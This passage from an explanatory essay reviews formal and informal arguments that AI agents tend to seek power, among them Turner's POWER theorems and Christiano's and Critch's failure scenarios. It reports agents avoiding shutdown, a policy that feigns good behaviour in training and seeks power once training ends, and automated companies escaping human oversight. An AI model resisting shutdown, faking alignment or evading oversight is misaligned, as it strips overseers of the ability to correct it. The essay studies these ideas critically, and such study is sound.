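|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | burn all |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4 | burn all |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4 | spare |

At a weight of w = 0.4, the agent cares about h and still destroys it. Δ is 4w, so the theorem's condition is 4 > 2 + 4w, which holds whenever w is below one half. A higher weight would not necessarily protect the people in h. If they liked the pattern 0101 and the agent cared strongly about having 1s there, the agent would overwrite the zeros.

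The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from h. In the example, the agent burns everything because it can use every unit. If its own region started as 1110, one unit from h would be enough, and an indifferent agent would have no reason to burn or spare the other three bits. The paper illustrates a cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to make and return it later, but its definition, read literally, excludes projects that run at a loss in their early steps.

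Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer critics. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, plentiful energy elsewhere does not protect h, because the agent can act in all regions at once and will strip h too if that yields a useful gain. Others had argued that powerful systems would behave ethically for the sake of trade. The model's agent trades only while trade brings in more than taking resources by force. People's safety therefore depends on how many resources the agent would use up in taking theirs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought it would use few compared with what it gained, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

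They called their theorems mathematically easy and the model simple. Its agent can find the best of all feasible strategies, which no real system can do. The model also cannot show when a system with limited abilities would begin to act this way, and it places the agent outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

### From survivors to reasoners

Writers from Alchian to Hanson attributed resource acquisition to selection, while Omohundro and his successors attribute it to the agent's own reasoning. Bostrom uses evolution mainly as a contrast. He argues that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them for its own sake.

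*The Selfish Machine*, a later paper on natural selection and AI, cites Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's 2019 argument that AI systems would have no drive for dominance because natural selection did not produce them. Instrumental convergence is a reply that accepts their premise, since a chess robot needs no evolved drive to recognize that a faster computer would be useful. *The Selfish Machine* sets this reply aside as separate from its subject.

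Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that a system with the goal of playing good chess should copy itself if it can play more chess that way. Here the agent chooses copying as a means to its goal, whereas a selection argument does not require that choice.

The proposed remedies also changed. Bostrom's 2004 remedy, the singleton, was meant to alter growth rates. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend either not building powerful agents that maximise a utility function, or choosing a utility function that gives the agent the right incentives in the regions where people live. Omohundro also wanted cooperative goals, but added laws and enforcement modelled on those that restrain human sociopaths.

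## 2019 to 2021: the theorem about optimal policies

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved that an agent will take resources from a region if its goal gives it too little reason to leave the region alone. They did not show how many goals are like that, so sceptics could still reply that anyone who expects machines to want power is projecting human instincts onto them. Turner and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute by proving something about goals in general. They asked whether, in a given environment, the best policy seeks power for most of the reward functions an agent might have. Their paper first appeared in 2019, and the version published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, is much more general than the early ones.

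Turner and colleagues keep the states, actions and transitions of a Markov decision process fixed and vary only the reward function.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is one of several definitions that philosophers have proposed, and turn it into a number. For a state s and a reward function R, the optimal value V\*(s) is the discounted total that the best policy collects starting from s. It measures how well an agent in s could do if R were its goal. The average of V\* over many reward functions measures how well the agent could do if its goal might be any of them. With two adjustments, this average becomes POWER:

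POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, which was 0.9 for the can-collecting robot, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and collects that reward whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step, since the weights on future steps, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ). The total alone would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

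A small example shows how the measure works. An agent in a start state can move to shutdown, which it can never leave, or to a hub. From the hub it must go to one of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there for good. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

In shutdown the agent collects the same reward at every step, so the POWER of shutdown is the average of one draw, 1/2. From the hub, the best policy goes to whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward and collects that reward from then on. The POWER of the hub is therefore the average of the highest of three draws. The chance that k draws all fall below x is x to the power k, and it follows that the average of the highest is

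1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

With three end states this is 3/4, and with nine it would be 9/10. These values are the same at every discount rate.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Going to the hub therefore seeks more POWER than going to shutdown. The definition compares the available actions with each other, not with the agent's present position. If the agent cares almost only about the distant future, its POWER in the start state is 4/5, because it can still choose among all four end states. Going to the hub lowers its POWER to 3/4 but is still the more power-seeking of its two moves.

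POWER also depends on how long an agent can remain in the states it reaches. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state from which it must return at once. Because it can occupy the neighbouring state only every other step, its POWER is about 0.59 at a discount rate of 0.9, compared with 2/3 if it could stay in either state. In simple deterministic worlds, an older measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is chosen arbitrarily, and that in some environments the result flips depending on whether that number is odd or even.

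### Counting rearranged goals

In the example, going to the hub is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4. On the same per-step scale, shutdown is worth its reward S, while the hub is worth (1 − γ)H + γM, where H is the hub's own reward and M is the highest of the three end-state rewards. Because S is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The probability that the hub is better is therefore the average of (1 − γ)H + γM, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4. For an agent that cares only about the next step, the two moves are equally likely to be optimal. At a discount rate of 0.9, the hub's probability is 72.5%, and it approaches 75% as the agent becomes more patient.

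These figures depend on the reward distribution we choose. If we were certain that the agent's only reward was in shutdown, shutdown would have the highest POWER and going there would be optimal. The early results assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed, but nobody chooses an AI system's goal that way. The 2021 version drops this assumption and uses a counting argument instead.

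Turner and colleagues define a reward function's orbit as the set of all the reward functions produced by rearranging its values among the states. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the first as favour the second. This is what they mean by "most reward functions".

Suppose the rewards of shutdown, A, B and C are 10, 7, 3 and 1 in some order, and only the distant future matters. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers. The agent goes to shutdown only when the 10 is there, which happens in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, it goes to the hub. Any four distinct numbers give the same result. If we also reassign the rewards of the start state and the hub, there are 720 arrangements, and the agent goes to the hub in 540 of them, which is again three quarters.

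The theorem also applies when we know the agent's reward function exactly, but it describes the rearrangements of that function and does not determine which group the function itself belongs to. If a designer gave the agent the reward function with the 10 in shutdown, the agent would shut itself down without contradicting the theorem.

### Why the proof works

The proof takes any arrangement that makes shutdown the best choice and swaps the rewards of shutdown and A. The highest reward is now at A, so going to the hub is best. Two different arrangements cannot turn into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. At least as many arrangements therefore favour the hub as favour shutdown.

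This argument proves only that the hub is the best choice in at least half of the arrangements. Swapping shutdown with B or C gives two more sets of partners, so the 6 arrangements that favour shutdown correspond to 18 that favour the hub. The pairing fails in the opposite direction because, if B has the highest reward, swapping shutdown with A leaves the hub as the best choice. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) later proved lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, which rise as more power is at stake. In the example, the hub's share is k/(k + 1) with k end states beyond it, so 99 end states would give 99%.

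In general, the proof needs a symmetry of the environment, meaning a way to swap states that turns everything the agent could do after one action into something it could also do after the other. Turner and colleagues then say that the second set of options contains a copy of the first. If the second set also has useful options outside that copy, optimal policies tend to favor the second action over the first, and not the reverse.

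### Keeping options open, and ending up in larger sets

Turner and colleagues prove two kinds of result from this symmetry. One concerns keeping options open and holds at every discount rate, but only if the copy matches step by step. The hub example fails this condition because the agent reaches shutdown after one step and A after two, so no swap of states can turn one path into the other. If we add a corridor that the agent must pass through on the way to shutdown, we can swap the corridor with the hub and shutdown with A, and the paths match. Going to the hub then tends to be optimal whether or not the agent is patient.

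Turner and colleagues suggest that the same result applies to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase removes options, so for most reward functions the best policy does not break it immediately. "Power-seeking" in this sense can therefore be harmless.

The stronger result drops the step-by-step condition, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Rewards collected along the way don't affect this average, which depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, meaning the share of its time that it eventually spends in each state. If one set of patterns contains a copy of a smaller set, and the remaining patterns share no states with either, then for most reward functions the agent does at least as well with a pattern from the larger set as with one from the smaller set. The hub example meets this condition without a corridor, because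 the three patterns "stay in A", "stay in B" and "stay in C" contain three copies of "stay in shutdown".

It follows that agents of this kind tend not to settle in any one particular state if there are others they could settle in. A robot may pass through the middle of a room, but for most reward functions it won't stop there for ever. An agent that enters shutdown cannot leave, so it can avoid ending up there only by not entering. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, with the ghosts and the maze but without the usual score. If going left would get the player caught, it leads to a single "game over" state, while thousands of long-run patterns remain available in the other directions. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the score in the real game.

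These conclusions about where agents end up hold exactly in the limit of unlimited patience. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER in the limit also does so for a sufficiently patient agent. Turner and colleagues left the connection between optimal behavior in the limit and optimal behavior for a very patient agent to future work.

### Seeking power can be a detour

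The best policy does not always tend to seek POWER, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. The following small map reproduces their figures. From the start, an agent can step to X or Y. In X it can stay or go on to Y, and in Y it can stay or go on to Z, where it remains. With independent uniform rewards and a very patient agent, X has POWER 3/4, because the agent can still settle in any of three places, and Y has POWER 2/3. Stepping to X therefore seeks more POWER. But X is the best place to settle for only a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, the agent should go straight to Y, because stopping at X only delays it.

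The counterexample matters for resources because acquiring them often takes time. Omohundro's chess robot with two years left does better to play chess than to spend a year earning money for hardware. Turner and colleagues' results are clearest for a fork where taking either branch makes the other's end states unreachable.

### Environments where the theorem does not apply

The symmetry is sufficient for the tendency, but many environments lack it. Suppose each exit from the hub is unreliable, so the agent reaches its chosen end state 90% of the time and otherwise ends up in shutdown. No swap of states can turn certain shutdown into a gamble, so the stronger theorem no longer applies. The hub is still the better choice in 18 of the 24 arrangements, because the agent prefers a 90% chance of the best end state whenever that state has a higher reward than shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge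 that irregular chance events can make their condition hard to satisfy, and hoped to extend the theory to cases that are "almost similar".

In other environments the tendency is absent. One example has an agent that can only output symbols and whose state is the string it has written so far. With two symbols and three steps, it can produce eight strings, four starting with each symbol. If the strings have distinct rewards, each first symbol is optimal in exactly half of the 40,320 ways to assign those rewards. Neither symbol ever leaves the agent with more options than the other, so neither is power-seeking.

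This example caused a long argument in the online discussion of the paper. A critic imagined a chatbot in a world like ours whose reward is the amount a customer pays. If some string of text could manipulate the customer into running a program that takes over most of the world's computers, an optimal policy might well write it. The reply was that this is only one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Nothing that happens in the world can stop this chatbot from writing or give it more symbols to write with, so most reward functions over its strings do not favour taking over computers.

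I think both sides had a point, and their disagreement shows that the theorem can settle little about safety. Even in an environment where no general tendency exists, an agent's optimal policy may be dangerous because its own goal rewards dangerous behavior.

The reverse is also possible. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* gives the example of a universe split into two halves, with a person in one and an AI system in the other. Neither learns anything about the other half until the end of time. The essay concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends on the structure of the environment.

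### How the choice of states changes the answer

The chatbot's critic also objected, more generally, that any environment becomes like the string example if its states include a complete record of the agent's past actions. Adding a record that affects nothing else should not change whether agents seek power, but it changes the count.

In the hub example, suppose the agent has three buttons, which lead to A, B and C from the hub and do nothing in shutdown. If the state includes a log of the button pressed, shutdown becomes three different states, one for each button. Both branches then lead to three end states, so the tendency disappears.

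| What counts as a different end state | End states through shutdown | End states through the hub | Arrangements that favour the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent is | 1 | 3 | 18 of 24 |
| Where it is and which button it pressed | 3 | 3 | 360 of 720 |
| Where it is, with shutdown split into a million variants | 1,000,000 | 3 | about 3 in a million |

Turner answered this kind of objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. In one version, a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and if the blog is part of the state, every state has the same POWER. Another version treats a single end state as a million states that look alike to us. Turner replies that we are not free to choose the model. It is determined by how the agent's observations are encoded (for example, as the set of possible game screens), how its actions are encoded, and which part of the world it interacts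 with. Someone who claims that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is really five googolplex different states is making a false factual claim about the encoding. If the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

This reply works well for Pac-Man, where the programmer decides what the agent sees, but it doesn't settle cases where the agent's observations include a log, such as a transcript of its own actions. In those cases the result depends on which goals we count. If a reward function can give different values to pressing a dead button once or twice, there are as many ways to prefer shutdown as to prefer the hub. If rewards ignore the log, the three versions of shutdown always share one reward, and the hub is again preferred in 18 of 24 arrangements. The critic suggested weighting reward functions by simplicity, since people are more likely to build agents with simple goals.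 The count would then better reflect the goals agents are likely to have, but the answer would depend on which goals are simple as well as on the structure of the environment.

### An optimal agent with no rivals and no copies

The theorem applies to an individual agent that already follows an optimal policy in an environment with the right symmetry. Under most rearrangements of any reward function, such an agent would keep its options open or avoid shutdown. The theorem doesn't cover which arrangement developers choose. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some arrangements are more likely than others, but that it may still be hard to find the ones without bad incentives.

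An optimal agent can use options that a real one would never find. Turner and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two rooms, each with an astronomically large number of actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards, the right room has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones. The right room then gives it only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average, so it does better in the left room. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, but their main theorems concern optimal ones. Turner and Tadepalli later acknowledged that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal and that the real world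 is not fully observable.

The results also support weaker conclusions about resources than about shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and one of their propositions limits how far POWER could support that conjecture. If an agent can move between two states with certainty in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 0.99, an agent that can rent spare compute in one step and release it in the next therefore has almost the same POWER with it as without it. Keeping a resource makes a large difference to a patient agent's POWER only if the resource is slow, costly or uncertain to regain, whereas shutdown is permanent by definition.

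In his thesis, Turner went further than the theorems. He wrote that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, and put the chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, though he did not lay out the full case for that figure. The NeurIPS paper was more careful, and warned that its results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner later rejected the idea that a reward function specifies what a trained system wants.

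Nothing in the model copies itself, and no agent gains a larger share of anything because it does well. Other agents can appear only as part of the environment's fixed transitions, like the ghosts in Pac-Man, which do not adapt to the player's goal. Turner and colleagues said they did not yet understand formally when or why an agent that seeks POWER would take power from others.

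## 2021 to 2023: from optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers only optimal policies, and training a neural network does not guarantee one. Some learning algorithms provably reach the optimal policy eventually, but they keep a separate table entry for every state. The proofs do not carry over to neural networks, which must generalise to states they have not encountered. In an online exchange with Turner, one critic said they knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, was not going to take over the world.

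Training also affects which goal a network learns, if it learns one at all, so counting all rearrangements of a goal equally, as the theorem does, may mislead. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) still assumed that the agent acts optimally for its goal, but counted only the goals consistent with its training.

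### Decision rules that can change target

In the 2021 proof, swapping the rewards of shutdown and another end state changes the agent's choice. Many decision rules, including poor ones, behave this way, and Turner and Tadepalli call such rules retargetable.

Suppose a rule has an adjustable input, such as a reward function, and A and B are two sets of outcomes. Some settings of the input make A more likely than B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if one fixed rearrangement of the input turns every such setting into one that makes B more likely. It is retargetable in n ways if n rearrangements do this, all of them produce allowed settings, and no two ever produce the same setting. The theorem is that, among all the allowed rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The proof pairs settings as before, but matches each setting that favours A with n settings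 that favour B.

Suppose Pac-Man's game can end in three ways: a ghost eats him, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. The endings have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and death has each utility in two of them. The table gives the chance of death under five rules for choosing an ending. The noisy rule picks each ending with a probability proportional to e^(u/5), where u is its utility, so better endings are more likely but never certain.

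| Rule | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 | Orders that favour survival | Orders that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best ending | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 2 |
| Pick at random among endings worth 5 or more | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 (and 4 ties) | 0 |
| Noisy rule | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 4 | 2 |
| Pick the worst ending | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 | 2 |
| Always pick death | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 6 |

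Under every rule except the last, the chance of death averages one third over the six orders. These rules depend on the endings' utilities and not their names, so each ending comes up equally often overall, and Pac-Man survives in two of the three. The second rule is a satisficer, which settles for anything good enough. It is no safer than maximising here, because most good-enough endings still require Pac-Man to escape the ghost. The last rule ignores the utilities, so changing them cannot retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability for any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, provided that the larger set of outcomes contains copies of the smaller one.

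The theorem replaces optimality with a weaker requirement, that the agent can bring about whichever ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. Pac-Man soon meets a ghost if he moves at random, but to reach a randomly chosen ending he usually has to stay alive.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Whether a trained agent has this competence depends on the training algorithm. Turner and Tadepalli analyze Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game gives rewards so rarely that learning algorithms struggle with it. Their analysis is semi-formal and includes no new training runs. They treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which takes in rewards and produces a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the resulting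 policy.

The player has five actions, one of which is "down". If an agent chooses its first action simply by picking the one with the highest reward, it will choose one of the other four for four fifths of the ways to assign five distinct rewards to the actions. This tendency is unrelated to survival, because the agent would show it even if going down were the only way to avoid death. To tend towards power, an agent has to be retargetable over what eventually happens to it.

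Turner and Tadepalli therefore look at the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, since the player can hold different items, have different scores and stand in different places. So a perfect planner that maximises a reward based on the final screen would leave the room under most reward functions.

Real learning algorithms have to discover the other rooms first. Suppose the reward is a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end. DQN, which DeepMind researchers published in 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so changing the rewards can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore the three rooms to the right, which contain a sword. If its agent stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two rewards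 makes it leave to get the sword. An agent able to collect both items would leave whenever both had positive rewards, so the tendency to leave could be stronger than the swap alone implies. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has found, can probably explore far more of the level, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them to many outcomes, and that sufficiently advanced ones will train agents that seek power in the real world. Their evidence is a single game that they analysed on paper. It supports the claim that an agent must be able to find an option before any reward can lead to it, but doesn't show that developers would choose the rewards that make a capable agent seek power. They say that their results are not concerning, or don't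 apply, if the AI's aims match people's interests, if its decisions aren't retargetable, or if they are retargetable only over immediate actions. They also don't see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent observes only in part.

Some ways of building an AI system don't give it a target that someone can swap for another. Turner's example is a system that learns by imitating people, which takes no utility function as an input and is biased towards what people already do.

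### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar start from CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its training had been consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end, and the agent acted on the unintended one.

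The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one member of this set, picked at random. They then put the agent in a state it never saw in training, where one action shuts it down. Shutdown is final, so the agent collects that state's reward only once, while the other actions lead to states it can revisit forever.

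The proof has three steps:

1. The agent received no rewards from the states it never visited, so swapping the rewards of two such states gives another goal that fits the training.
2. Suppose shutdown is best under some goal. Its reward must then be larger than that of any state the agent could revisit often enough. After a swap with one of those states, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, and shutdown is no longer best.
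3. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

"Often enough" means that the discounted number of visits is greater than 1. If the agent can reach a state in one step and stay there, a discount rate of 0.9 gives 10 visits. If the agent needs three steps to reach the state and can return only every fifth step, the count is 0.9² / (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 1.98. At a discount rate of 0.5, the second count falls to about 0.26, and the swap no longer works.

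In one example, an agent can shut down and receive a reward once, or stay in one of three other states and receive that state's reward at every step. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying is worth ten times the state's reward. If the rewards are 10, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in some order, the agent shuts down only when shutdown has the 10, since the best alternative is then worth 7. It carries on in the other 18 of the 24 orders, or three quarters of them. If the rewards are 10, 7, 3 and 1, it always carries on, because the best reward outside shutdown is at least 7 and staying there is worth at least 70.

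The first step of the proof needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar do not list. If an action the agent did not take in training leads to one of the unvisited states, moving a large reward there could make its training behaviour a mistake, in which case the new goal would no longer fit the training. This problem does not arise in CoinRun, because nothing the agent does in a training level can take it to a level with the coin elsewhere.

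Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions of their own:

| Assumption | Its role in the proof | When it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | Lets a reward function predict its choices in a new state | The network has habits that depend on context and follow no single goal |
| Training picks that goal at random from the set | Makes each goal as likely as its swapped partners | Training favours some goals, such as simple ones |
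| States and actions are finite | Lets the proof count rearrangements | The environment is open-ended |
| Rewards are never negative | Makes carrying on at least harmless | Carrying on has costs that shutdown would end |
| The discount rate is high | Makes repeated visits worth more than one large reward | The agent cares mainly about the near future |
| The new state leads to no training state | Leaves all the rewards ahead open to swapping | New situations lead back to familiar ones |

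The assumption about negative rewards matters a lot. If all rewards lie between −2 and −1 and the discount rate is 0.9, shutting down gives a total discounted reward of at least −2, while continuing forever gives at most −10, so the agent shuts down whatever its goal.

The assumption that the goal is chosen at random matters even more. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown k times as likely as each of its swapped partners. The proof then guarantees only that the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + k). With n = 3, this lower bound is 75% if k is 1, but 25% if k is 9. A developer who trains an agent to accept shutdown in many settings is trying to make k large, and the theorem does not show whether that training succeeds.

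Turner objected to the assumption using an experiment in which a network controls a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Most reward functions that fit this training assign arbitrary rewards in new mazes, so a randomly chosen one would rarely send the mouse to the top right. The trained mouse tended to go there, as Turner had predicted by assuming that training strengthens whatever usually went along with reward. Krakovna replied that the set of reward functions that fit the training was never meant to predict behaviour in general, and that avoiding shutdown could be predictable even when most other behaviour isn't. She added that the work assumed standard reinforcement learning and was not about language models.

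The maze result is good evidence against a uniform choice, and so against the figure n/(n + 1), but it is not evidence that trained agents accept shutdown. Turner still expected capable agents with goals to pursue similar means, but he thought the proof gave no valid reason to expect this.

### Reward as a way of shaping networks

Turner had a more basic objection, which also applied to his own theorem. In 2022 he argued that a trained agent does not optimise reward. In the methods he had in mind, which adjust a policy directly, reward is only part of the rule that changes the network, although a textbook may describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal.

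For example, a toy robot picks up a piece of rubbish with probability 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is the only number in its network. If it picks up the rubbish and receives a reward r, the simplest method of this kind, with a learning rate of 1, adds r × (1 − probability) to h. Starting from h = 0, where the probability is one half, a reward of 1 raises h to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, while a reward of 2 raises them to 1 and 73%. The larger reward changes the robot more, but the change makes it pick up rubbish more often, which is different from seeking rewards.

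Turner imagined a person who rewards such a robot by pressing a button. A more capable robot might work out what the button does, but if training has strengthened only its rubbish-collecting, it has no evident reason to seize the button. He compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their main aim.

The argument does not rule out that some agents pursue reward, and Turner accepted that an agent explicitly designed to maximise reward would. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* narrows the claim to one that is hard to dispute: a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise its reward function. Critics said the original argument covered a narrow class of systems that excludes people and language models. Turner later conceded that a language model already has a concept of reward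 before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen its reasoning about reward, though he still didn't expect reward to become its main aim without deliberate effort.

Most reward functions favour keeping options open, but if reward functions are not the goals of trained agents, we can infer little from this about most trained agents. In May 2023 Turner added a warning to his online introduction to the theorem, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote elsewhere that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the subject and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers.

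Turner criticized his paper with Tadepalli less harshly. It treats the reward as an input to training and analyzes how the trained policy changes with it, so the reward doesn't have to be the policy's goal. Extending the result to power-seeking in advanced agents depends on a further assumption, labelled in the paper as speculation, that different rewards would instil different internal goals.

### What the theorems still support

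Before he changed his mind, Turner defended the study of optimal agents as a simplified first step. He argued that we can sometimes rule out some behaviour by a capable agent without knowing what it will do, just as we can be confident that Garry Kasparov won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. If avoiding shutdown plainly serves most goals better, a capable agent should notice this.

The StarCraft critic replied that an optimal policy is like a cheat sheet that lists the right answer for every state, so reasoning about it can mislead us about agents that must work things out. The critic also suggested that networks might be good at learning rules of conduct and bad at learning to plan, in which case agents could earn high rewards without pursuing resources as a means to other goals. Turner eventually wrote that the critic had been right about optimal policies, but he still thought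 the theorems were informative about a system's internal planning. If a system predicts the outcomes of its plans and scores them with its own utility function, the counting argument applies to that function, regardless of how training produced it.

Another defender of Krakovna and Kramar's proof argued that the agent need not contain an explicit reward function, provided that it behaves as if it were maximising one. Turner replied that almost any observed behaviour fits some reward function, and that the difficulty is predicting behaviour in advance. Both points seem right. The proof does not require an explicit goal inside the network, but it does require the agent to pursue a consistent goal in situations it has never encountered.

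The remaining claim is about individual systems. If a system plans competently for outcomes, and training does not strongly favour the unusual goals, it will probably avoid shutdown and keep its options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that results of this kind are more likely to be predictive where agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

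Neither theorem supplies the condition about training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason why training might favour the dangerous goals. Suppose a policy has acquired a broad goal that its developers did not intend, and understands that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour. It will behave well in training to avoid the penalty, and the high reward it earns will reinforce that goal. Once it detects that training is over, it will seek power more directly.

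In the earlier calculation, this would push k below 1. But a policy with the intended goal would also behave well in training and earn high reward, so reward alone can't make the unintended goal more common. The argument works only if the unintended goal appears first or is easier to learn, which depends on the network and its training data.

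## 2019 to 2023: competition as the cause

Training can count as a kind of selection, because it keeps what performs well and drops the rest. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued this in *What failure looks like* (2019), three years before Turner and Tadepalli's paper on trained agents. Others then applied the idea to competing companies and to populations of AI systems.

### Selection inside training

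Machine learning tries out an enormous number of policies and refines those that do well on a training objective. Christiano expected this search eventually to reach policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve particular goals. Some of these policies might happen to seek influence, much as corrupt bureaucrats or companies obsessed with growth do. Influence-seeking policies would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence.

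Suppose a search covers 1,000 policies. Eighty pursue the goal the developers intended, 20 seek influence and understand that they should perform well for now, and the other 900 do neither and perform badly. If only the good performers survive, the influence-seekers go from 2% of the policies to 20%. Selection doesn't change the four-to-one ratio between the first two groups, so the influence-seekers' final share depends on how often the search finds each kind.

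Christiano did not know how often that would be. He saw reason for alarm in the first argument, that many different goals lead to seeking influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He saw reason for reassurance in the way training changes successful policies gradually, so a policy may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once it is that sophisticated, however, it may still misunderstand the goal slightly, and a change that makes it seek influence a little more could improve its performance as much as a change that corrects the misunderstanding.

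He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. He did not support these judgements with an experiment or a formal model.

The 1,000 policies are a simplification. Most training adjusts a single network, and the competitors are the slightly different versions it could become at the next step. Christiano's claim about training is therefore a prediction that an individual system will seek influence, even though it relies on selection. Instrumental convergence explains why training might come across many influence-seeking policies, and selection explains why it does not remove them.

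The argument also applies to a population of AI systems after training. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Christiano compared efforts to suppress such systems to an immune system. These efforts work only while the suppressors know more than the systems they police, and if people automate the policing, the AI systems that do it are subject to the same pressure. He thought the concern was the same whether the trial and error took place inside one computer or across an economy in which engineers kept adjusting automated companies.

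In his scenario, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. They then have less reason to cooperate, and a war or serious cyberattack could set off a collapse. One reader objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police one another.

### The production web

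Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described disasters that require no scheming system. His March 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, defines a RAAP as a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one member.

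In the first of Critch's "production web" stories, technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that automate less fall behind, so every company is under pressure to automate. The most automated companies begin to trade with one another in materials, construction and robotic manufacturing, until together they can operate without anyone outside the network. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who receive generous severance packages.

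Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies adopt digital currencies because banks are too slow, so auditors lose the records they need to understand what the companies are doing. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them, and low prices make it hard to show a court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

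Critch then changed who does what:

| Version | Whose work goes first | How payments keep up | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers | Companies switch to digital currencies | They lose track of the companies |
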